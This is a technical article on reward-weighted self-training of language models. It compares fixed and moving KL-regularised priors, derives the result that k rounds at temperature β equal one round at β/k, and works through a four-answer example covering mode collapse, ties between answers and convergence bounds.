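# Fixed and moving priors in reward-weighted self-training

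## What reward-weighted self-training does

Reward-weighted self-training is a family of methods for improving a language model using its own answers. The model writes many answers to each prompt, a scoring rule assigns each one a number, and further training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Developers can run this cycle once or repeat it, with each new pass reweighting the answers of either the original model or the model from the previous pass. From the second pass on, these two choices generally produce different models, even with the same prompts, scores and training software.

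### Policies, rewards and rounds

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability that depends on the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the model as one distribution over complete sequences. This loses nothing as long as the score also applies to complete answers.

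The model's probability distribution over answers to a prompt is called its policy. It is written π(y|x), the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The base policy, π₀, is the policy before reward-based training starts.

A reward r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x. It can come from a second model that predicts which answers people prefer, or from an automatic check, such as comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or running a program against tests. The source of the score hardly matters for the theory, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) uses a single objective for both.

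Each round of reward-weighted self-training involves sampling answers from the model, scoring them and training the model on them. Each answer gets a weight that increases with its reward, and training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the weighted sum of the answers' log-probabilities. Apart from the weights, this is the same as fine-tuning on human-written examples, so ordinary fine-tuning software can do it.

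*Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows that if answers come from a distribution q and carry weights w, the best-fitting policy gives each answer a probability proportional to q times w. Suppose a model gives two possible answers to a prompt with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and their weights are 1 and 9. Both products are 0.9, so after rescaling, each answer has a target probability of 0.5. Training approaches this target if there are plenty of samples and the model is flexible enough. Further passes over the same weighted answers bring the model closer to the target but not past it.

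### Distance and temperature

The usual measure of how far a policy has moved is the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler), the average log-ratio of two distributions:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π₀(y))

The sum runs over all answers. For the move from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5), the log-ratios are log(0.5/0.9) = −0.59 and log(0.5/0.1) = 1.61. Their average under the new policy, 0.51, is the KL divergence. A KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same. It also depends on their order, so averaging the opposite log-ratios under the old policy gives a different value, 0.37.

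Distance matters because reward alone is a poor guide. A policy that maximises average reward and nothing else puts all its probability on the best-scoring answer, or on several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and they point out that it would happen even with a reward that captured human preferences perfectly. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty and maximise

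average reward − β · KL(π ‖ reference policy)

The reference policy, also called the prior, is the policy from which the penalty measures distance. The temperature β sets the price of distance in units of reward. At β = 1, the move to the even split has to earn at least 0.51 in extra average reward to be worth making; at β = 0.1 it has to earn only 0.05. So a lower β lets reward count for more. (The same word also names a setting that makes a model's word choice more or less random when it generates text. That is a separate quantity.)

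The policy that strikes the best balance is the reference policy reweighted by exp(r/β). At β = 1, one extra unit of reward multiplies an answer's weight by about 2.7, and at β = 0.5 by about 7.4.

### The two rules

With the sign ∝ for "proportional to", and πₖ for the policy after k rounds, the rules are:

- **Fixed target:** π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), with the base policy always as the reference.
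- **Moving prior:** πₖ₊₁(y|x) ∝ πₖ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), with the latest policy as the reference.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares fixed and moving priors. In that paper, the prior moves through reference resets, in which the developer replaces the reference policy with the current one during penalised training and then continues training.

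In round one, the two rules give the same target because the latest policy is still the base policy. In round two of the two-answer case, the moving prior is the even split, and applying the weights 1 and 9 again gives 0.1 and 0.9, while the fixed target is still the even split.

This difference depends on how often the prior is updated, not just on how long training lasts. An algorithm that Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) study in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* allows the two to be varied separately. It samples answers from a frozen copy of the policy, takes S gradient steps (small adjustments of the parameters) on the weighted answers, and only then updates the copy. All S steps between updates reduce the KL divergence from the same reward-weighted distribution. A run of 1,000 steps therefore moves the prior once if S is 1,000 and a hundred times if S is 10. Wang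 and colleagues weight answers by the raw reward, not its exponential, but the number of steps and the number of prior updates can be separated in the same way with either weight. They also prove that, in a choice among finitely many options with a single best one, the policy converges on the best option for any fixed S, provided the learning rate is small enough and the number of updates to the copy grows without limit.

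Training on fresh samples can still aim at a fixed target. If the developer samples answers from the latest policy πₖ but multiplies each weight by π₀(y|x)/πₖ(y|x), πₖ cancels out of the product and the target stays fixed. Shu and colleagues derive this correction and stress that leaving it out changes the policy that training fits. Similarly, online reinforcement learning with a penalty towards the base policy keeps drawing new answers, but its optimum stays the same because the samples are only used to estimate an objective whose reference policy never changes. The rules differ in which policy exp(r/β) multiplies, and this can't be determined from the number of gradient steps or the age of the samples.

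### Origins in expectation-maximization

The loop is older than language models. In *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1997) mapped a learning procedure that Hinton had proposed in 1989 onto expectation-maximization (EM), a statistical method from 1977 for fitting models with hidden variables. The mapping let them identify conditions under which an update is guaranteed to raise the average return, even when it changes the parameters greatly.

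Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, turned the idea into a practical method for robots. Their controller tried motor commands with random variation, and a regression then refitted it to those commands, giving more weight to those with higher rewards. The EM framework needs positive rewards because it treats them as an unnormalised probability distribution. Peters and Schaal's rewards were unbounded, so linear rescaling could not make them all positive, and they used an exponential transformation. A simulated arm with three degrees of freedom learned to follow a figure of eight after about two hours of real-time training, and an arm with seven took about six hours.

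Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, spell out the same argument for language models. Imagine a yes-or-no event, "this answer is good", whose probability is proportional to some non-decreasing function f of the reward. Training should raise the probability of that event under the policy. Computing it directly would mean summing over every possible answer, so EM works with a lower bound on its logarithm, which involves an auxiliary distribution q over answers. Up to a constant, the bound is

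average of log f(r) under q − KL(q ‖ π)

EM raises the bound in two alternating steps:

1. The E-step holds the policy at πₖ and picks the best q, which is proportional to πₖ · f(r). In practice this means reweighting samples from the current policy.
2. The M-step holds q and picks the policy with the smallest KL(q ‖ π). This is fine-tuning on the weighted samples.

If both steps are exact, the bound never falls from one round to the next. Reward-weighted regression is the case where f is an exponential.

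If f(r) = exp(r/β), multiplying the bound by β gives the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the current policy, which is the same penalised objective as before. Each E-step therefore solves the penalised problem exactly, and the M-step makes the solution the next reference policy, so EM as written uses a moving prior.

Korbak and colleagues start from the same bound but keep π₀ fixed, which lets them interpret the fixed target in Bayesian terms. The base policy is the prior, exp(r/β) serves as the evidence, and the reweighted policy is the posterior. With a moving prior, each posterior becomes the next prior and is updated on the same evidence again. In statistics, this would count the same observations more than once. It is acceptable in training because a reward is not an observation, but the repeated updating helps explain why k ideal rounds have the same effect as one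 round at temperature β/k.

Using an exponential to make rewards positive can change which policy is best in tasks that involve a sequence of rewarded decisions. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) shows this, contrary to Peters and Schaal's assumption that a strictly increasing transformation of the kind they used would leave the best policy unchanged. The paper's own convergence proof allows only linear transformations. When each complete answer has one fixed score, the best answers stay the same, since a higher score always means a larger weight. The transformation still affects how quickly probability concentrates on those answers and how much remains on the others after a given number of rounds.

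Self-training of language models mostly used the loop with filters, which give a weight of one to answers that pass and zero to the rest. In *STaR* (2022), a model writes out its reasoning and is fine-tuned on the attempts that reached the correct result. For problems it got wrong, the model is shown the correct result and writes a justification for it, which is added to the training data. The process then repeats. The method only works if the model already has some ability to improve on, and GPT-2, an early and small model, had too little even for arithmetic.

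In *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) applied a similar loop to machine translation. They ran several training steps on each batch of samples to avoid generating more. On a German–English benchmark, the average reward rose from 70.9 after ordinary supervised training to 77.8 with one batch of the model's own translations and 83.1 with a second batch from the improved model. Those gains do not isolate the effect of a new prior, because the filter also became stricter during the training on each batch. Singh and colleagues simplified the scheme for mathematics and programming problems, where an automatic check marks each answer right or wrong. Work on current reasoning models still uses the EM vocabulary. *TEMPO* (2026) alternates between recalibrating a critic, which it calls the E-step, and updating the policy on questions that have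 no answer key.

### A running example

A case with four possible answers to one prompt is small enough to work through by hand.

| Answer | Base probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 |
| B | 0.09 | 1 |
| C | 0.008 | 2 |
| D | 0.002 | 2 |

The temperature is β = 1. The base policy nearly always gives the worthless answer A, and its average reward is 0.11. C and D are equally good. They might be two correct proofs of the same theorem, one by a familiar route and the other by an unusual one. The base policy gives D about once in 500 samples and C four times as often.

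## One reweighting of the base policy

For a single prompt, the penalised objective gives every policy π a score:

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The policy with the highest score is the fixed target, written π*:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Z is also the average weight, exp(r/β), of the base policy's answers.

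### Why there is a single best policy

Taking logarithms in the definition of π* gives an expression for the reward:

r(y) = β · log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β · log Z

If this expression replaces r(y) in J, the base policy cancels out and leaves

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* scores β · log Z and every other policy scores exactly β · KL(π ‖ π*) less. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves the result this way for any β above zero and any reward that is bounded above, which keeps Z finite. The proof is not specific to text, and *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) applies the same identity both to a generator's outputs and to the random noise from which the generator makes them.

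*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* reaches the same result with calculus, by setting the derivative of the objective to zero, subject to the probabilities adding up to one. At the optimum, r(y) − β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for every answer. This quantity is an answer's reward minus a penalty for how much its probability has risen. If it were higher for one answer than for another, shifting a little probability from the second to the first would raise the objective.

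Because β · log Z is a constant in the shortfall formula, any step that raises J lowers KL(π ‖ π*) by a proportional amount. Longer training with a fixed reference can therefore bring the policy closer to π* but can't change π* itself. Weighted fine-tuning on the base policy's answers minimises the divergence in the opposite order, KL(π* ‖ π), which is also zero only at π*. The two methods therefore produce the same policy if the model can represent π* and training reaches it.

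### The running example

At β = 1, the four answers work out as follows.

| Answer | Base probability | Weight exp(r) | Product | Fixed target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.900 | 0.739 |
| B | 0.09 | 2.72 | 0.245 | 0.201 |
| C | 0.008 | 7.39 | 0.059 | 0.049 |
| D | 0.002 | 7.39 | 0.015 | 0.012 |

The products add up to Z = 1.219. C and D together rise from 0.01 to 0.061, and the average reward rises from 0.11 to 0.32. The worthless answer A still takes up nearly three quarters of the output.

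The target scores higher than the alternatives. Its expected reward is 0.322 and its KL divergence from the base policy is 0.124, so its score is 0.322 − 0.124 = 0.198, which is log Z. The base policy has no KL penalty and scores 0.110. A policy that always gives C earns the full reward of 2, but its KL divergence from the base policy is log(1/0.008) = 4.83, so it scores −2.83, which is worse than not training at all at this temperature.

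Dymetman shows that the target π* has the smallest KL divergence from the base policy among all policies with the same average reward. In the example, any other policy with an average reward of 0.32 would have a larger KL divergence from the base policy.

### The fixed target as a posterior

The Bayesian reading by Korbak and colleagues becomes literal if we assume that a judge approves answer y with probability exp(r(y)/β). By Bayes' rule, the probability that an approved answer is y is then π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, which is π*, and Z is the overall approval rate. A probability can't exceed one, so the proof assumes that rewards are never positive. If the reward has a maximum, subtracting it from every reward meets this condition without changing π*, because it multiplies all the weights by one constant, which then cancels.

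In the running example, subtracting 2 gives approval probabilities of 0.135 for A, 0.368 for B and 1 for C and D. A developer could get exact draws from π* without training by sampling from the base policy and keeping each answer with its approval probability, but would discard about five samples in six.

Korbak and colleagues therefore separate choosing the target distribution (modelling) from producing answers that follow it (inference). Reinforcement learning with a penalty is one way to do inference, and filtering samples as they are generated is another. A bad result can come from a target that doesn't match what people want or from a poor approximation to a good target.

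This reading also gives a reason for the KL penalty, which can otherwise look arbitrary. Korbak and colleagues report that maximising reward without the penalty degrades language models, while a method that matches a target distribution without reinforcement learning gets results comparable to penalised training. They attribute the good results to the matching. This seems a fair argument for having a target distribution, but a weaker one for this particular distribution, since they describe the exponential as the standard way to turn a reward into a distribution and mention other ways.

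The Bayesian reading also doesn't make π* a justified belief about which answers are good. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* calls exp(r/β) a pseudo-likelihood. In ordinary statistics, a model of how the data arose fixes the likelihood, but here the developer chooses how strongly a given reward counts as evidence by picking β. The reading is literally true only in narrow cases. For example, if r is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive and β = 1, then π* is the base policy's distribution of texts given that they are inoffensive. The prior is how often the base policy writes each answer. C ends up four times as probable as D because the base policy already wrote C four times as often, and the reward contains no evidence for that preference.

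Korbak and colleagues concede that their account offers little guidance on settings such as β and doesn't yet explain why average reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during training, as earlier experiments had found. The formula partly explains this pattern, because if rewards under the base policy are normally distributed, the gain in average reward from π₀ to π* is exactly proportional to the square root of the divergence as β varies. But each π* is the ideal target for one value of β, and a model partway through training need not match any of these targets.

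### What "keeping base-policy mass" means

People often say that a penalty towards the base policy preserves what the base policy could do. For the fixed target, we can make this claim precise.

Every answer the base policy can give keeps a positive probability, because exp(r/β) is positive for any finite reward, but reweighting can't add an answer whose base probability is zero, whatever its reward. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) note in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* that a method that exponentially reweights a frozen reference policy can only preserve or reweight the kinds of answer already present in that policy.

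The odds between two answers change by a factor that depends only on their rewards:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂) · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

Z cancels in the ratio of two answers' probabilities, so their odds don't depend on the other answers. In the example, the odds of A over B start at 10 to 1 and end at 10/2.72, or about 3.7 to 1. C and D have equal rewards, so their odds stay at 4 to 1.

There is also a limit on how much any single probability can change. An answer's probability changes by the factor exp(r(y)/β)/Z. Since Z is an average of the weights, it lies between the smallest and the largest of them. If R is the gap between the highest and lowest rewards, then

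exp(−R/β) ≤ π*(y)/π₀(y) ≤ exp(R/β)

With R = 2 and β = 1, reweighting can multiply or divide an answer's probability by at most 7.4. The actual changes are smaller. C and D become 6.1 times as likely, and A becomes 18 per cent less likely. The bound holds even for a harmful answer whose reward is too high. It applies to one reweighting, and each further round with a moving prior loosens it.

### When the fixed target is itself narrow

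All these guarantees weaken quickly as β falls. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalised optimum gives every action a nonzero probability if the reference policy does, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse. The proof is right, but the conclusion is too strong, because a nonzero probability can be too small to matter.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
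| Base policy | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
| β = 1 | 0.739 | 0.201 | 0.049 | 0.012 |
| β = 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 0.188 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.0000002 | 0.0004 | 0.800 | 0.200 |

At β = 0.1, the model would give A about once in five million samples. The bound on probability changes still holds, but it allows changes by a factor of up to 485 million. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty as needing careful tuning and as merely opposing a pressure to collapse that comes from maximising expected reward. The table fits that description.

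As β approaches zero, the target approaches the base policy restricted to the top-scoring answers, which in the example gives 0.8 to C and 0.2 to D. Dymetman shows that the target's KL divergence from the base policy approaches −log of the base policy's chance of giving a top-scoring answer, which is log 100 ≈ 4.6 in the example. When β is exactly zero, every split between C and D has the same score, but even a very small penalty breaks the tie in favour of the base policy's proportions.

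The point at which β becomes too small depends on the base policy. Dymetman calculates this for rewards of one for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one. A target of 90 per cent correct answers requires a β of about 0.23 if the base policy is right 10 per cent of the time, and about 0.45 if it is right half the time. The same β can therefore change one model slightly and another drastically.

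*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) takes this further, arguing that the loss of variety after reinforcement learning is often optimal under the objective, so even perfect optimisation would produce it. The argument relies on the odds formula and has two parts.

At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-reward answer by exp(100), or more than 10⁴³. Two answers of nearly the same quality then can't both appear regularly unless the base policy's odds were almost as extreme in the other direction. If the answer that is less likely under the base policy has the higher reward, the two become equally likely only when β equals the reward difference divided by the log of the base odds. For A and B, this is 1/log 10 = 0.43.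 For two peaks in a simulated reward function, GX-Chen and colleagues predicted a crossover at β = 0.132, and the preferred peak did switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

When two answers earn the same reward, β has no effect on their odds. If the base policy makes one correct proof much more likely than another, so does π* at every value of β. This is the usual situation in mathematics and programming, where every correct answer earns the same reward.

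Both parts are mathematically correct, and the first is hard to dispute as a practical concern if developers really do use such low temperatures. The second depends on what counts as collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues call a target diverse only if all high-reward answers have high probability. By that standard, a split of 0.8 and 0.2 falls short, and 0.999 and 0.001 clearly fails. Dymetman treats the same distribution as the ideal, because it keeps as much of the base policy as is compatible with always being correct. With equal rewards, the target is as narrow or as broad among correct answers as the base policy. In the published version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) claim only that common settings "tend to specify" targets concentrated on a single high-reward region.

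They propose changing the rewards. Among answers above a quality threshold, they use the one with the highest probability under the base policy as an anchor. Every other answer above the threshold gets the anchor's reward plus β times the log of the ratio of the anchor's base probability to its own. In the running example, D's reward would rise from 2 to 2 + log 4 = 3.39, and C and D would each have a probability of 0.047.

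They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output a random whole number, either 1 or 2, with full reward for either. With ordinary rewards, all but one of the runs ended up giving only one number, mostly 1, which the base policy favoured. With the adjusted rewards, many runs kept both numbers in nearly equal shares. Changing the target clearly changed the outcome, but the ordinary runs probably went further than their target required, since π* keeps the base odds between 1 and 2 at every β. If a run stopped giving one of the numbers altogether, training missed its target, unless the base policy hardly ever gave that number. A simulation in the same paper, with 100 possible answers, tests the formula more cleanly. In that simulation, two equally rewarded answers kept the fifteenfold ratio that the reference policy gave them.

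## Repeated reweighting with each new policy as the prior

With a moving prior, each round multiplies the latest policy by exp(r/β) and rescales. If every round reaches its target exactly, the policy after k rounds is

πₖ(y) = π₀(y) · exp(k · r(y)/β) / Zₖ, where Zₖ = Σ π₀(y) · exp(k · r(y)/β)

After k rounds at temperature β, the policy is the fixed target with β/k in place of β. Five rounds at β = 1 therefore lead to the same policy as one round at β = 0.2.

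### Why the rounds add up

The proof is by induction. For k = 1, the formula is the fixed target itself. Suppose it holds after k rounds. The next round multiplies πₖ by exp(r/β) and divides by a constant c, the average of exp(r/β) under πₖ:

πₖ₊₁(y) = π₀(y) · exp(k · r(y)/β) · exp(r(y)/β) / (Zₖ · c)

The two exponentials combine into exp((k + 1) · r(y)/β). Since the probabilities must sum to one, Zₖ · c equals Zₖ₊₁, so the formula also holds after k + 1 rounds. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give this proof in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*. The effective temperature is the same for every prompt, although Zₖ varies.

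Each round adds r/β to an answer's log-probability and subtracts a constant shared by all answers to the prompt. In the running example, the log-odds of C against A rise by 2 every round, however far the policy has already moved.

The identity applies even when nobody sets a KL penalty. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies image generators that learn from their own published output. A user generates several images and keeps a favourite, and the next model trains on the favourites. If users choose among K candidates with probability proportional to exp(r), then for large K each generation's distribution is close to the previous one times exp(r). After t generations, the result matches penalised training at β = 1/t. Expectation-maximization already links fitting a model to selected samples with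 maximising a penalised reward, which makes this connection less surprising than it is to Ferbach and colleagues, who note that the two look different.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* derives the same β/k for reference resets in language-model training, and the proxy reward in its runs was roughly what the formula predicts.

The final policy depends on k and β only through their ratio, so ten rounds at β = 10 give the same policy as one round at β = 1. A reader therefore can't tell much from β about how far a moving-prior method can move the policy without also knowing the number of rounds.

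The identity also covers tasks in which the model acts, reads a reply from a tool and acts again. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) derives the penalised optimum for such tasks, using models that solve mathematics problems by writing code and reading its output. In its formulas, the value of a position is β times the log of an average of exponentials under the reference policy. If each round's policy becomes the next round's reference, these logs cancel in a chain, and the values from k rounds add up to k times the value that a single round at β/k would assign. This holds even if the tool's replies are random, as long as each round solves the penalised problem. With random replies, weighting whole transcripts by exp(r/β) gives a different result, because it also credits the model's choices for lucky replies.

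### Unequal temperatures and changing rewards

The induction still works if the temperature or the reward changes between rounds. With reward rᵢ and temperature βᵢ in round i,

πₖ(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r₁(y)/β₁ + r₂(y)/β₂ + … + rₖ(y)/βₖ)

If the reward stays the same, the effective temperature is one over the sum of the inverse temperatures from each round. Suppose a developer makes later rounds more cautious by doubling the temperature each time, from 1 to 2 to 4 and so on. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … never exceeds 2, so the effective temperature never falls below 0.5. In the running example, C and D together would never get past 0.26. If the temperature instead rises by one each round, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, but slowly. It takes 83 rounds to reach 5, compared with five rounds at a constant β = 1.

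With the base policy as a fixed reference, the developer can produce the same sequence of targets by lowering the temperature to β/i in round i. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares resets with this schedule because the two methods differ only in how training reaches each target.

If the reward changes between rounds, the final policy depends on the sum of the rewards. For example, rewarding correctness in one round and brevity in the next gives the same policy as the reverse order, or as two rounds that each reward the average of the two scores.

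Order matters if the rewards respond to the policy. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) model users whose tastes drift towards whatever the generator shows them. An item's reward is how well its features match the users' current tastes. The sum formula still describes the generator if users choose among many candidates, but the rewards in the sum now depend on the earlier policies. An item that is common early on shifts tastes towards itself, so its reward is higher later.

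Wei and colleagues prove that, if each model trains only on the users' choices, every item has an equilibrium in which the model produces only that item and tastes have settled on it. If an item with distinct features starts with a large enough share, and tastes start close enough to it, the combined share of all its rivals shrinks geometrically. The starting point can therefore determine which item takes over, whereas with a constant reward and exact rounds, only the best-scoring answers that the base policy can give survive in the long run.

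The sum formula also fails when two rewards act within the same round. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) considers a loop in which a share q of the selections follows one reward and the rest follow another. Each round then multiplies the policy by a weighted average of two rescaled exponentials, which is not the exponential of the average reward.

For example, three answers might start with equal probability, with one group of users scoring them 2, 1 and 0 and another scoring them 0, 1 and 2. If the groups take turns, each answer has a total score of 2 after two rounds, and all three return to a probability of one third. If each group instead makes half of the selections in every round, the first and third answers get an average weight of (e² + 1)/2 = 4.19, while the second gets e = 2.72. After two such rounds, the second answer's probability has fallen to 0.17.

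### The running example over ten rounds

At β = 1, the exact rounds give these probabilities:

| Rounds | A | B | C | D | Average reward | Variance of reward | KL from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.739 | 0.201 | 0.049 | 0.012 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.426 | 0.315 | 0.207 | 0.052 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.133 | 0.268 | 0.479 | 0.120 | 1.46 | 0.52 | 2.49 |
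| 5 | 0.004 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 0.188 | 1.94 | 0.07 | 4.22 |
| 10 | 0.0000002 | 0.0004 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 2.00 | 0.0004 | 4.60 |

The combined probability of C and D rises from 0.01 to 0.26 after two rounds, 0.94 after five and more than 0.999 after ten. The probabilities after five and ten rounds are the same as those for the fixed target at β = 0.2 and β = 0.1.

B's share grows in the first two rounds and then shrinks. An answer's share grows in a round only if its weight is above the average weight under the current policy. B's weight is always 2.7. The average is 1.2 in the first round and 1.7 in the second, but 3.2 in the third, because by then the policy often gives C and D. A developer who stops after two rounds gets a model that gives B, the mediocre answer, more often than either the base policy or a fully trained model.

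### The limit and what happens to ties

As k grows, the effective temperature approaches zero, so the policy approaches the base policy restricted to the top-scoring answers, which is also the limit of the fixed target. Each round, the weight of any other answer shrinks by a constant factor relative to the largest weight.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that their selection loop converges to this limit in KL divergence, even when users choose among only a few candidates. The proof requires the base policy to give the top-scoring set positive probability. This condition can fail for continuous outputs such as images, where a single best image may have probability zero. The policy then keeps concentrating near the maximum, but the base policy restricted to the top-scoring set is undefined, so it can't be the limit.

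C and D keep their ratio of 4 to 1 throughout, so D grows from one in 500 samples to one in five only because A and B disappear.

This holds only if the tie is exact. If D earned 2.01 instead of 2, its odds against C would grow by about 1 per cent each round. D would become as likely as C after 139 rounds, and after 1,000 rounds the model would give D about 5,500 times as often as C. A moving prior with no stopping point therefore magnifies any consistent difference in the scores, however small, and preserves the base policy's preferences only where the scores are equal.

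Repeated reweighting also doesn't restore a tied pair's ratio if something else disturbs it. Wei and colleagues find a version of this in their model. When two items have identical features, an equilibrium with only one of them is not stable in the usual sense, because users' choices can't undo a small shift of probability to its duplicate. Similarly, an accidental change in the ratio of C to D would carry over into every later round, because the next reference policy would include it. With the base policy as a fixed reference, the target ratio stays at 4 to 1 however the current policy has changed.

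### How fast reward and distance grow

Let λ be the inverse of the effective temperature, so that λ = k/β after k rounds, and treat it as a continuous quantity. As λ rises, the log of an answer's probability changes at a rate equal to its reward minus the current average reward. Averaging over all answers gives a simple rule:

rate of change of the average reward with λ = variance of the reward under the current policy

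A policy whose answers all score the same has nothing to gain from reweighting. One whose answers vary a lot in quality improves quickly.

In the running example, the variance starts at 0.12 because the base policy gives A nearly every time. It peaks around the second round and then falls. The gains in average reward follow the variance, at 0.21, 0.51, 0.63, 0.35 and 0.12 over the first five rounds. A small gain in the first round is therefore weak evidence that later gains will be small, since it may only mean that good answers are still rare.

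Ferbach and colleagues prove a related result for whole rounds instead of a continuous λ. In their loop, each round raises the average of exp(r) by at least (K − 1)/K times the variance of exp(r) divided by its maximum, where K is the number of candidates per choice. If the reward has a ceiling, the total gain is limited, so the variance falls to zero. In the example, the average reward can rise by at most 1.89, from 0.11 to 2.

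The KL divergence from the base policy grows at a rate of λ times the variance, so a given variance adds more divergence late in training, when λ is larger, than early on.

The clearest case is a normal distribution of rewards under the base policy, with variance 1 and β = 1. Each round multiplies the density by exp(r), which raises the average reward by exactly 1 and leaves the variance unchanged. After k rounds, the average reward has risen by k and the KL divergence from the base policy is k²/2, although the KL divergence between consecutive policies is only 1/2.

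Ten rounds thus take ten steps of 1/2, which add up to 5, but the tenth policy is at a distance of 50 from the base. KL divergences don't add along a path, because each is an average under a different policy. The first step's distance of 1/2 is an average over answers from the policy after one round. The tenth policy gives answers that each earlier round strongly favoured, and over those answers the first round's log-ratio averages 9.5. In the running example, the first five steps are 0.12, 0.28, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. They add up to 0.91, but the fifth policy is 4.22 away from the base.

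So limiting each step only weakly limits the total change. A developer who monitors only the distance from the latest reference policy could measure 1/2 in every round while the model moves far from where it started.

The normal case is a poor guide to long runs, though. The base policy would beat a score ten standard deviations above its own average only about once in 10²³ samples. Real rewards often have a maximum, and if the base policy can reach it, the distance from the base policy is bounded too. In the running example, that distance never exceeds the limit policy's 4.61, however many exact rounds are run.

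After a finite number of exact rounds, a moving prior gives the best trade-off between reward and distance from the base policy, as a fixed prior does, but with a smaller penalty on distance. Three rounds at β = 1 give the policy that is optimal for a fixed prior at β = 1/3. Xiong and colleagues instead treat the choice of reference as a choice between two objectives. In their account, training optimizes this trade-off when the reference is the base policy, but maximizes reward alone when the reference is the last policy, and the penalty then limits only the size of each update. This correctly describes where the two rules end up if training continues indefinitely.

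### A guarantee on the remaining gap

The identity leads to a bound on how much reward is still missing after k rounds. For one prompt, let p₀ be the probability that the base policy gives a top-scoring answer. Then

highest reward − average reward of πₖ ≤ β · log(1/p₀) / k

The bound follows because πₖ maximises a score equal to the average reward minus β/k times the KL divergence from the base policy. The limit policy earns the highest reward and has a KL divergence of log(1/p₀) from the base, so its score is the highest reward minus β · log(1/p₀)/k. The score of πₖ is at least this high, and its average reward is at least its score because the KL penalty is never negative.

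Huang and colleagues prove the bound without using the identity. They call the update mirror descent, the name for a family of optimisation methods that take repeated steps with a penalty on the distance from the last point. They show that the gap between the average reward and the top reward after each round is at most β times that round's increase in the log-probability of a top-scoring answer. That log-probability starts at log p₀ and can't rise above zero, so the gaps over all k rounds add up to at most β · log(1/p₀). The average reward never falls from one exact round to the next, so the last gap is the smallest and is at most the total divided by k. This argument is longer than the one above, but it bounds each round separately, so it is a better starting point for analysing approximate rounds.

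For many prompts, Huang and colleagues state the bound in terms of the base policy's coverage, the average over prompts of one over the probability of a top-scoring answer. One over that probability is the number of samples it takes on average to see such an answer, so a smaller coverage number is better. The average gap is then at most

β · log(coverage of the base policy) / k

Because of the logarithm in the bound, a much weaker base policy requires relatively few extra rounds. At β = 1, reducing the guaranteed gap to 0.1 takes 47 rounds if the base policy produces one top-scoring answer per 100 samples, and 139 rounds if it produces one per million. These counts assume exact rounds, but a real round can only reweight answers that appear in its samples.

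The average in the coverage number is sensitive to hard prompts. Suppose the base policy gives a top-scoring answer half the time on one prompt and once in 1,000 samples on another. Its coverage is (2 + 1,000)/2 = 501, with a logarithm of 6.2. Averaging the logarithms for each prompt instead gives 3.8. Huang and colleagues prove a bound for each version, and the second is tighter.

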